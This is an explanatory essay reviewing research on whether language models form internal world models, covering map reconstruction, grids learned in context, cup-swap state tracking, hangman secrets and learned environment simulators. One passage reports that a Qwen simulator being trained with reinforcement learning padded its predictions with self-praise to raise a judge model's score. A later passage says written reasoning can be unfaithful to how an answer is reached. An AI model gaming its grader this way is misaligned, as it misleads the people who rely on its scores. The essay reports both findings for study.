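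Marcus's examples come from mid-2025 or earlier. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made such a move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegal moves within four to six moves. Grok 3 missed a completed line in tic-tac-toe when Marcus replaced X and O with other letters. ChatGPT called the American comedian Harry Shearer British, and Claude calculated 8.8 − 8.11 as −0.31.

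These examples are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Developers have replaced all the models involved, and the best current ones do research-level mathematics, so the subtraction error is especially out of date. A list of striking failures also doesn't show how often a system fails. To find out whether the chess problem persists, someone would have to count illegal moves by current models in long, unusual games, with outside tools switched off because a chatbot could avoid illegal moves by running a chess program.

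Marcus's general claim was already too strong when he made it. He accepts the Othello board as the only solid example of a model inside such a network. But a 2024 study had found board representations in networks trained on chess, and Anthropic's researchers had replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California and got California's capital as the answer. Researchers can locate and edit these representations, even though they aren't databases. His demand for stability is harder to answer. If a model calls Shearer American on one day and British on another, depending on conversational details unrelated to him, then it isn't relying on a single record of his nationality.

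### Training for consistency

If training causes some of the incoherence, better training should reduce it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same random walks through Manhattan as the original study. They went through the data six times instead of once because they found that one pass wasn't enough. An ordinary network then scored 65% on compression, compared with 50% in the original study. The two studies used different networks and testing procedures, so extra training may explain only part of the difference.

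A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it can predict the next one without gathering everything it needs from the past in one place. Teoh and colleagues therefore also added a small second network during training. It takes the main network's final activations at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the main network's final activations at the next position. This trains the main network to keep information that it will need later. If both networks predict perfectly, the activations must contain a complete belief state.

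Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, studied a more common change, training the network to predict several future tokens at once. They trained on the shortest paths through Manhattan. The table gives the results of both studies, but its two halves aren't comparable because the random-walk networks faced detours on 75% of turns and the shortest-path networks on only 1%.

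| Training routes | What the network learns to predict | Compression | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Next token | 65% | 85% |
| Random walks | Several tokens | 64% | 95% |
| Random walks | Next token and next activations | 71% | 95% |
| Shortest paths | Next token | 11% | 69% |
| Shortest paths | Eight tokens | 11% | 72% |
| Shortest paths | Eight tokens, with activations tied to the real route | 14% | 73% |

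Predicting several tokens can also teach a network false connections. Zhong and colleagues give an example with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a small network that learned to predict two steps ahead began to treat them as interchangeable and strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data. Tying the predicted activations to those the network produces on the real route reduced such errors in larger networks but didn't remove them.

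These changes help, but the shortest-path networks are still far from having a coherent map. The choice of routes made a much bigger difference in the original study. The benefits for ordinary text also seem small so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, and the best version of their method raised average accuracy on eight standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%. The benefit may be larger later in training. Zhong and colleagues cite *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues, as evidence that networks with more accurate internal models have more potential to improve after pre-training.

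### A flawed model or none

People's internal models are patchy too. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people in San Diego tended to place Reno to their north-east, although it lies to the north-west. The participants seemed to infer this from Nevada being east of California. Marcus accepts that a useful model can be incomplete and sometimes wrong, so errors alone can't show that a network has no model. But this defence doesn't work for the shortest-path network, because a person with a slightly distorted map of Manhattan can still drive round a closed street.

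*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) distinguishes factual errors from internal inconsistency. If a system draws all its answers from one stored state, they will agree with each other even when that state is wrong. Suppose a network treats one southbound street in Manhattan as northbound. If the error is in an internal model, the network should make the same mistake whichever way it reaches the street, and should plan detours as if the street ran north. All its answers would be right for a city identical to Manhattan except for that street's direction. If the direction it gives the street depends on how it got there, no single map fits its answers.

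The reconstruction of Manhattan was a search for such a map. It needed limits on the number and length of the streets, because with enough imaginary streets almost any set of routes would fit. The errors also have to fit together, because predictable errors can come from a shortcut, as the language models' mistakes about removed objects did.

A network can also combine coherent models with shortcuts. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the answer "Austin" through both two-step reasoning and a shortcut, and a network could have a coherent map of one district but only memorised routes through another. So it makes more sense to test each area separately than to judge the network as a whole.

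The same approach would make Marcus's chess examples more informative. After an illegal move, a researcher could ask the system in several ways where each piece is and which moves are legal. If the answers consistently put one piece on the wrong square, and the illegal move would be legal with the piece there, the system has a flawed model of the board. If it consistently gives the right position but still makes the illegal move, it probably has a good model and failed to use it. If its answers about where the pieces are change with the wording of the question, there is little sign that it has a model of that position.

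## Can a network build a new model from its prompt?

Training builds whatever is stored in a network's weights. A network trained on millions of taxi routes may contain a map of Manhattan, but training built that map. The network itself can build a model only while it runs, in its activations or in the text it writes. To test whether it can build one in its activations, researchers need to choose something to model that it can't have seen in training and put all the evidence about it in the prompt.

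A test that gives a network a finished model can show that the network can use a model, but not that it can build one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) describes two toy systems that must either repeat a digit or flip it, depending on a hidden switch. One example is enough to reveal the switch's setting. Both systems work out the setting and report it correctly, but only one copies it into the memory that controls its answers. Given only the example, the system that copies the setting is always right, and the other is right half the time. If a researcher writes the setting into that memory for them, both are always right, even though only one can do this for itself.

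The two main theories of how a network learns from its prompt differ on how much of a new model the network builds.

### Choosing among concepts from training

If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this by what the network had to do in training. A document usually sticks to one "concept", such as a short biography, which tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a network has to infer its concept from the text so far. It can treat a prompt in the same way:

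p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Suppose there are only two, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and they are equally likely at the start. If each example is four times as likely under the nationality concept, three examples make the odds 64 to 1, or about 98%. This is the same kind of updating as for the belief state of the printer, with the concept as the hidden state.

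Xie and colleagues prove that predictions of this kind become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, if the examples are informative enough and the training data included the concept. They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when the training text came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from five new concepts. In this experiment, then, the networks only used the prompt to select a concept they had already learned in training.

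A network with a larger range than five concepts might manage more. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* cites work by Panwar and colleagues in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even for classes of function that were absent from their training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a network could handle some new concepts by applying general operations, such as copying or reordering, to new material. It is then hard to tell whether the network is selecting a model or building one. Wu argues that a learner may have a language in which it could express an idea, even if it has not constructed the idea and cannot use it. By that standard, a network that forms and uses a combination nobody has written down before has built something.

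The theory also has trouble with the details. Imagine that a network has seen several tosses of a bent coin and puts the chance of heads at 60% for each of the next two tosses. It could first imagine the next toss and then predict the one after. Its prediction might become 62% after an imagined head and 57% after an imagined tail. The average has to stay at 60%, because an imagined toss contains no new evidence:

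0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.6

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this requirement, known as the martingale property, and found that language models violate it. The models' uncertainty also didn't fall with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. They conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their results seem to rule out the exact version of the theory, but an approximate one could still be useful. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account for large models in practical settings.

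### Running a learning algorithm

The other theory is that the network runs a learning algorithm on its prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set up a simple case. They pick a list w of 20 random numbers and make a prompt of pairs (x, y), where each x is another list of 20 numbers and y = w · x. The prompt ends with a new x, and the network has to predict its y. Every prompt has its own w, so the right w can't be stored in the weights.

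Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, and von Oswald and colleagues in 2023 argued that a transformer with suitable weights can solve such problems by gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks. A version with a single number shows how. Start with w = 0 and repeatedly apply

w ← w + 0.1 × Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the correct value of 2. The prediction for x = 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and approaches 6.

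The first of these steps is something that attention can do. Starting from w = 0, the prediction after one step is

0.1 × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × 3) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

This compares each example's x with the new x and uses the results as weights in a sum of the ys. Attention does the same with its keys, queries and values, except that it also applies a softmax. Further layers could carry out further steps.

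On this theory the network does build something, because it has no estimate of w until it reads the prompt. It learns how to make that estimate during training. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as "learning a learning algorithm". Each training prompt uses a newly drawn function, so training rewards any procedure that works for all of them.

But the argument concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that the claim is too strong for real language models, which learn from ordinary text. It notes that the sums above come out the same in any order, but language models often give different answers when the examples are reordered. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, accuracy varied by 10 to 40% depending on the order of the same four examples. Gradient descent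 that takes the examples one at a time also depends on their order, so this objection is strongest against the version that uses them all at once.

A list of 20 numbers is a very simple model. Most internal models that interest researchers have parts that relate to each other, like the squares of a board or the streets of a city.

### A grid hidden in a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk, which starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a neighbour above, below, left or right. The network, Llama 3.1 8B, received only the list of words visited, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". When the walk was long enough, the network assigned nearly all of its next-word probability to neighbours of the latest word.

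The same 16 words can fill the grid in about 21 trillion ways, or about 2.6 trillion if we count rotations and reflections as the same grid. Training may well have taught the network about grids in general, but the network can't have stored all these arrangements. If it represents the right arrangement, it has therefore built that arrangement from the prompt, even if a Bayesian would describe this as selecting one arrangement from trillions.

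To look for a representation, the researchers averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the 16 averages varied most, and plotted the averages along them. After a long walk, the plot looked like the hidden grid. They got similar results with words arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the ring.

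The prompt didn't always replace what the network had learned in training. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week around a ring in a new order, the top two directions still showed the usual order. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions, but the network followed the new order when given enough context.

Plots can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when neighbours have similar activations:

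E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The sum counts each pair twice. For example, the grid could be two-by-two, with "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "car" and "egg" below them, and each word's activation vector could have just two numbers.

| Arrangement of the activations | apple | bird | car | egg | Energy | Energy as a share of the total for all pairs |
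|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape as the grid | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 8 | 0.50 |
| "Bird" and "egg" swapped | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 12 | 0.75 |
| Same shape, half the size | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.50 |
| All in one place | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Undefined |

The raw energy can fall because the activations take on the grid's shape, but also because they shrink or collapse to a point. Park and colleagues ruled out a collapse by rescaling the activations to a standard spread and finding similar, though noisier, results.

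The energy reached its lowest value shortly before the network's accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues infer that the network learns the structure first and then uses it to predict, and they suggest that it carries out a process that minimises the energy. They prove that activations with minimal energy must produce a plot of this kind if they haven't collapsed. The proof explains the shape of the plot, but it doesn't show that the network carries out an energy-minimising process.

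In a small intervention, they also moved the activations for the latest word, along the top two directions, to the average position of a different word. The network's most probable next word was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases on the grid, or 68% when they used three directions, compared with 17% without the change. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude only that these directions have some causal role. Even that can be interpreted in more than one way, because the edit may simply make the network process "apple" as if it were "sand". A network that had stored which words followed "sand", but had no map, would respond in the same way.

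### Copying as a rival explanation

Any two successive words in the walk are neighbours, so a network can do well by finding an earlier "apple" and predicting whatever came after it. Park and colleagues calculated how quickly accuracy would rise if the network could copy perfectly as soon as it had seen a word once or twice. The network's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly. But a network that copies imperfectly, and improves with more examples, could also produce a slow rise.

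*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* makes a strong case for copying. An induction circuit has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads carry information about each word to the next position. Induction heads use this information to find the word that followed the previous occurrence of the latest word. The post repeats Park and colleagues' grid experiment, reaching about 90% accuracy, then switches off some of the network's 1,024 heads.

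| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Does the plot still show the grid? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 85% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | No |

With the induction heads turned off, the grid remained, but the network could no longer use it well. This is hard to explain if the network gets its predictions from the grid.

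The post attributes the grid's shape to the previous-token heads. They mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. We can check this on the two-by-two grid. Give the four words unrelated vectors a, b, c and e, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, so they have no grid shape. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

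apple = a + (b + c)/2

bird = b + (a + e)/2

car = c + (a + e)/2

egg = e + (b + c)/2

The squared distance between "apple" and "bird", and between every other pair of neighbours, is now 1. The squared distance between "apple" and "egg", and between "bird" and "car", is still 2. These are the squared distances between the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Averaging with neighbours has produced the grid, although nothing in the procedure represents rows, columns or directions. In the post, the same procedure applied to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each produced a clear four-by-four grid.

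The post acknowledges gaps in this explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so it's unclear why the grid takes so long to appear. Accuracy also kept rising with longer walks when the induction heads were turned off, so the network probably has other methods. Still, accurate next-step predictions and a plot with the right shape are both weak evidence that a network has built a map. A better test would require an answer that the network can't copy from its prompt.

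### Two steps down

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, each pairing one word with the word two steps below it on the hidden grid. It then gives a new word and asks for its partner. Paired words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't find the partner by copying a word that followed the new word there. The prompt still contains enough information to find it. Two words that are two steps apart in a straight line share exactly one neighbour, while diagonally adjacent words share two, so the straight lines can be worked out from the walk. The examples then show which of those lines leads down.

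Lepori and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line, and gave each network 1,000 different assignments of words to positions. The activations took on the shape of the grid or line, as in the earlier study. But the networks still did badly on the task, scoring about 40% at best, on the 16-word grid, for both the two-step rule and an easier one-step rule.

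Even 40% overstates what they had worked out. For the one-step rule, picking any word that has appeared next to the given one is right 33% of the time on the small grid and about 50% of the time on a line. This doesn't work for the two-step rule, but there the six examples and the question use up 13 of the 16 words, and none of those 13 can be the answer. Choosing at random from the other three is right a third of the time, without any knowledge of the grid.

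When Lepori and colleagues instead listed the words with their coordinates, some of the networks scored above 75% on the small grid. So these networks could learn the rule from examples and apply it to a grid described to them, but they couldn't turn the walk into a grid they could use. Wu's two systems show why a network can have one of these abilities without the other.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* for a prompt if it helps cause the network's response, and *inert* if researchers can read it but the network doesn't use it. They conclude that the grids are largely inert. In another test, the network only had to continue the walk. It did so reliably when the walk was part of its own reply, but not when the walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens in between. The grid was equally clear in the activations in both cases. The activations for words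 reflected the grid's shape less in the examples of the rule than in the walk. Using walks of 1,500 words didn't help.

None of these tests changed the activations, so they are indirect evidence about what the network uses. If the copying explanation is right, "inert" may also overstate what the network has built, because it implies a finished but unused map. The network may hold only a trace of which words have appeared next to each other.

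### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of them did much better than the smaller networks on lines, where each word has at most two neighbours, so the order is fairly easy to rebuild link by link. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Telling them the size of the grid, and that the examples link one position to another, improved their scores, but not to 100%.

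The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid, so they could also apply the rule. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but an answer counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually made it perform worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. These results suggest that in 2025 written reasoning didn't reliably make up for the lack of a usable internal grid.

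### Demonstrations from other grids

A network might fail this task because it can't tell what the walk is for. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by putting complete worked problems before the real one. Each demonstration had its own walk, its own examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer. The words were in different places each time, so a demonstration could show the network what to do with a walk without revealing the grid for the real problem.

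Accuracy rose in all nine models tested. For three sizes of Qwen3, it rose on all five layouts, including triangular grids and a grid whose edges wrap round. It rose even when the demonstrations used different layouts from the final problem. Demonstrations hadn't helped in an earlier test by Lepori and colleagues, but that test used only three and kept every word in the same place.

Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes to tell which words were neighbours in the grid. The probes worked about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the extra accuracy didn't come from a clearer representation of the grid. The demonstrations moved the representation to a different part of the activations, so a probe trained with demonstrations failed on activations without them. Words in the examples of the rule also took on more of the grid's shape, which Lepori and colleagues had found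 to be weak there.

To test whether the network used the grid, the researchers erased the directions that their probes relied on. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions by the same amount. The table shows how much each erasure lowered the log probability of the right answer for the smallest Qwen3 network on the four-by-four grid.

| What they erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
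|---|---|---|
| The grid | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |
| Difference | −0.104 | 0.054 |

The difference rose in all 15 combinations of network and layout, and the rise was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that demonstrations make the network rely more on the grid. But in this table, the difference rose because random damage did much less harm with demonstrations. The harm from erasing the grid hardly changed, increasing in eight combinations and decreasing in seven. The effects are also small. A fall of 0.106 means the right answer lost about 10% of its probability, whereas editing one disc in the Othello network changed nearly all the moves that depended on it. The networks probably make some use of the grid, but most of their performance seems to come from something else.

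Much of the improvement comes from elimination, because the demonstrations taught the networks to choose one of the three unused words. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours but keeps the words, the Qwen3 networks did almost as well as before. The researchers say elimination doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the networks picked the right one of the three more often than chance. They add that their definition covers only a fixed layout, which is a map on Andreas's scale, and that they haven't tested whether a network can build a model of something that changes.

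### Newer models

The same study includes what seem to be the only published results on this task for models much newer than GPT-5. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, and told them to reply with a single word and no explanation. They set reasoning to "low" for Gemini and turned it off for the other two. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% of the answers right.

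Elimination can't explain a score like that. Shuffling the walk also clearly lowered these models' accuracy, so they were using information about which words were neighbours. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can take in a new spatial layout from raw observations and, with little or no written reasoning, answer questions about it that it couldn't answer by copying. The models needed many worked problems first, though, and the walks covered at most 25 words.

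Nobody outside the companies can probe or edit the activations of these models, so we don't know how they do it. GPT-6.1-Terra might form a map of the grid and read the answer from it. Or it might only record which words were neighbours, and look for a word that shares exactly one neighbour with the word in the question. Both methods would give the right answer here. More questions, or more varied ones, about the same grid would make it easier to tell which method the model uses. For example, a question could ask for the shortest route between two words when a third is blocked.

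## Can a network build and use models by writing out its reasoning?

GPT-6.1-Terra could answer questions about a hidden grid without writing anything first, given enough worked examples. Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and what they write can itself serve as a model. Writing didn't reliably help GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 with the grid, but there is a mathematical reason to think a network can't do some other tasks without it.

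### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses this "shell game" as an example of a task that a transformer can't do in one pass if the list of swaps is long enough.

| Positions swapped | Cups from left to right |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| First and second | B A C D E |
| Second and third | B C A D E |
| First and fourth | D C A B E |

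The order of the swaps matters. Making the first two swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E. A light switch is much easier to track, because only the number of presses matters, and a network can count all the presses at once.

If the network uses the obvious method of working down the table row by row, it eventually runs out of layers, because each row depends on the one before and has to be computed in a higher layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that information moves only upward through the layers, so a result from a high layer can't return to the low layers that read the next swap.

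A better method combines the swaps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, but longer lists need more rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reports that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are roughly those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Following five cups is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, and a standard conjecture holds that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, every transformer that answers immediately must fail on some long enough list.

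A network can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Once it has written "B C A D E", the result computed by all its layers is part of the input, so the lowest layer can use it at the next step. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the network gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow the cups, or anything else with a finite number of states and fixed rules. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them.

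### A thousand swaps

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of this task with 60 possible arrangements. Networks that wrote down every intermediate arrangement were right every time, even with 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Networks trained to answer without writing down the arrangements could follow roughly the first 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

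Much larger networks can fail on much shorter problems. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two rearrangements of five items. It got 3 of 100 right without written reasoning and 96 of 100 with it. The theorem can't explain this failure, because a network with eight layers can learn to handle far more than two steps. Qwen had probably never learned to do the task in one pass, and without written reasoning it usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. Written reasoning can therefore help a network with tasks it could have learned to do in one pass, as well as tasks no network of its depth could do that way.

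Lee also gave each model five lists of 1,000 room swaps among five people, and counted an answer as correct only if all five final rooms were right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five lists by writing out their reasoning, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. Four other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 28,000 tokens per list. A mistake in one row of a written record like this carries over into the next.

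In another version, the models only had to list the swaps, and an ordinary program applied them in order. Eight models, including Terra, solved all five lists. Two small models with 4 billion weights solved three each. Five lists are too few to rank the best models, but the difference for Terra is large. Terra could read every swap correctly and failed only when it also had to keep track of the rooms.

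### Why a chatbot can't keep a secret word

Written text also gives a network a memory, which matters when it has to stick to a choice. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a theorem about hosts that can see only the public conversation. Suppose the player knows the word fits "_ a _ e", so it could be "cake" or "game", and guesses K. The host should reveal a K if the word is "cake" and say there isn't one if it is "game". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the host's probabilities for each reply must be the same too and can't be right for both words.

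The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A network that always chose "cake" after the same opening message could work out its choice again at every turn, without storing it. So the theorem rules out a freely chosen secret, but not every consistent host. Transformers have this limit because chance comes in only when the program picks a token, and a random choice that isn't written down is lost.

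Reasoning models can write a secret word in their hidden reasoning, but Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat services discard this reasoning between turns. They documented the resulting failures in ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

In a controlled test, the researchers used four open models and stopped each game after four turns. They then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the host for the secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five words that fitted the clues. The host passed if it had kept the secret and confirmed only the word it revealed. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

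| What the host could reread | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did badly because they store what was said in the conversation, and the host never says its secret. A private note of under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning, was usually enough. One model, Qwen3 32B, still did badly at diagnosis with the note and had a strong tendency to give the illness away.

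### A program that imitates a game

A list of positions records one state at a time, but a program can contain the rules, so a computer can run it to work out what would happen after moves nobody has made. Such a program is a simulator in Andreas's sense.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested whether writing such programs helps. The tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and what each action does. In one version, the language model kept notes in ordinary text. In another, it also had to write and maintain a program that imitated the game. A third version added regular prompts to simplify the program, and a fourth also had the model replay its past actions in the program and compare the predicted screens with the recorded ones. Replay can reveal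 errors in a program but can't prove it correct, because two programs can agree on every past move and differ on the next.

Having to write a program didn't always help by itself. GPT-5.5 scored higher when it only had to keep notes. The version with replay ranked first in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, even the version that only had to keep notes completed every level of all 25 public games, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Every version could write and run short scripts at any time, so these results don't show that text alone is enough. Rodionov also didn't test the models on unpublished games. Still, the models had to work out the rules by playing, so this is a much more direct test of building a model than the earlier tests with cups.

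### A new probabilistic model for each question

Many everyday questions have no exact rules to discover. If a friend lists the results of a few canoe races and asks who will win the next one, we have to guess how strong each rower is and how hard each was trying. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that people answer such questions by building a small mental model for each one. They tested the idea with a system that uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to build a model for each question.

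The language model first translates the reported results and the questions into code. It then describes what might matter, including things the story leaves out, and lists which factors depend on which. Finally, it writes a probabilistic program, which makes random choices. For canoe races, the program might randomly pick a strength for each rower and an effort for each race, and use them to decide the winner. A separate interpreter runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the reported results, and uses the rest to answer the questions.

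A simplified example shows why this could help. Suppose a rower is equally likely to be strong or weak, and strong rowers win 80% of their races while weak ones win 20%. After three wins and one loss, the odds that the rower is strong are

(0.8/0.2)³ × (0.2/0.8) = 16 to 1

or about 94%. Before the loss they were 64 to 1, or about 98%, so one upset should make little difference. Wong and colleagues noticed that language models answering alone sometimes let a single upset cancel or reverse everything else.

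They compared the system with people in three experiments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon.

| Experiment | What the story gave | People who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results and a detailed account of how strength, effort and so on affect them | 78 |
| 2 | Results and a brief account that only named the main factors | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a new detail written by another participant, such as an injury or an energy drink | 20 |

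People gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were. The system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as two halves of the participants matched each other. Llama alone usually matched people less closely, whether it answered directly or reasoned in writing first. The gap was largest in the third experiment, although the system and Llama did about equally well in the biathlon.

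This is good evidence that the program adds something the same language model lacks when it answers alone. But the study measures how closely answers match people's, and people may be wrong. The test of new details was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers used only 9 of 81 comments, choosing ones about a single athlete and a single event or fact. Llama 3.1 70B is also an old model without special training in reasoning. Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better alone but also to write better programs, and their study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

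The system also had trouble inventing basic concepts that its examples lacked. Its prompt contained example programs for other situations, and it could rearrange their parts to fit a new sport. But given a comment that someone was fast until an ankle injury in the fourth match, it often wrote programs that didn't limit the injury's effect to later matches. It handled such comments once the researchers added an example with events ordered in time.

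### Predicting how an environment will respond

A language model can also act as the simulator itself. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained two language models to predict what an agent will see after each action in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines and phone apps. If the agent runs a program that needs too much memory, for example, the model should predict the error message. In each case it computes

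next observation = f(instructions, earlier observations and actions, latest action)

and it reasons in writing before it predicts. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions, followed by training on examples with written reasoning and then reinforcement learning.

To test the models, the team compared 2,170 predictions with what real environments had returned. Another language model scored each prediction for accuracy, consistency and other qualities. The training raised the larger model's average from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without this training, so the larger model's lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. All the models did worst on search, where the best score was 37.8, because a model can't work out the current contents of the web by reasoning.

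Scores from a language model can also mislead. During reinforcement learning, the network learned to include praise for its own output in its predictions, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team added automatic checks and stricter scoring rules to counter this.

In another experiment, reinforcement learning on command lines alone also improved predictions for search, software tools and programming. The team takes this as a sign that the network learned general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the network may mostly have learned what sort of answer the task requires.

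The scores don't show whether these networks contain a representation of each environment's state, but other systems can use the networks as models either way. The Qwen Team trained agents in the simulated environments and reported larger gains than from training in real environments alone.

### When the reasoning doesn't produce the answer

A network can write out a sensible model and then answer without using it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes written reasoning as faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning. If the information instead goes straight from the prompt to the answer, the reasoning may look plausible but doesn't show how the network produced the answer.

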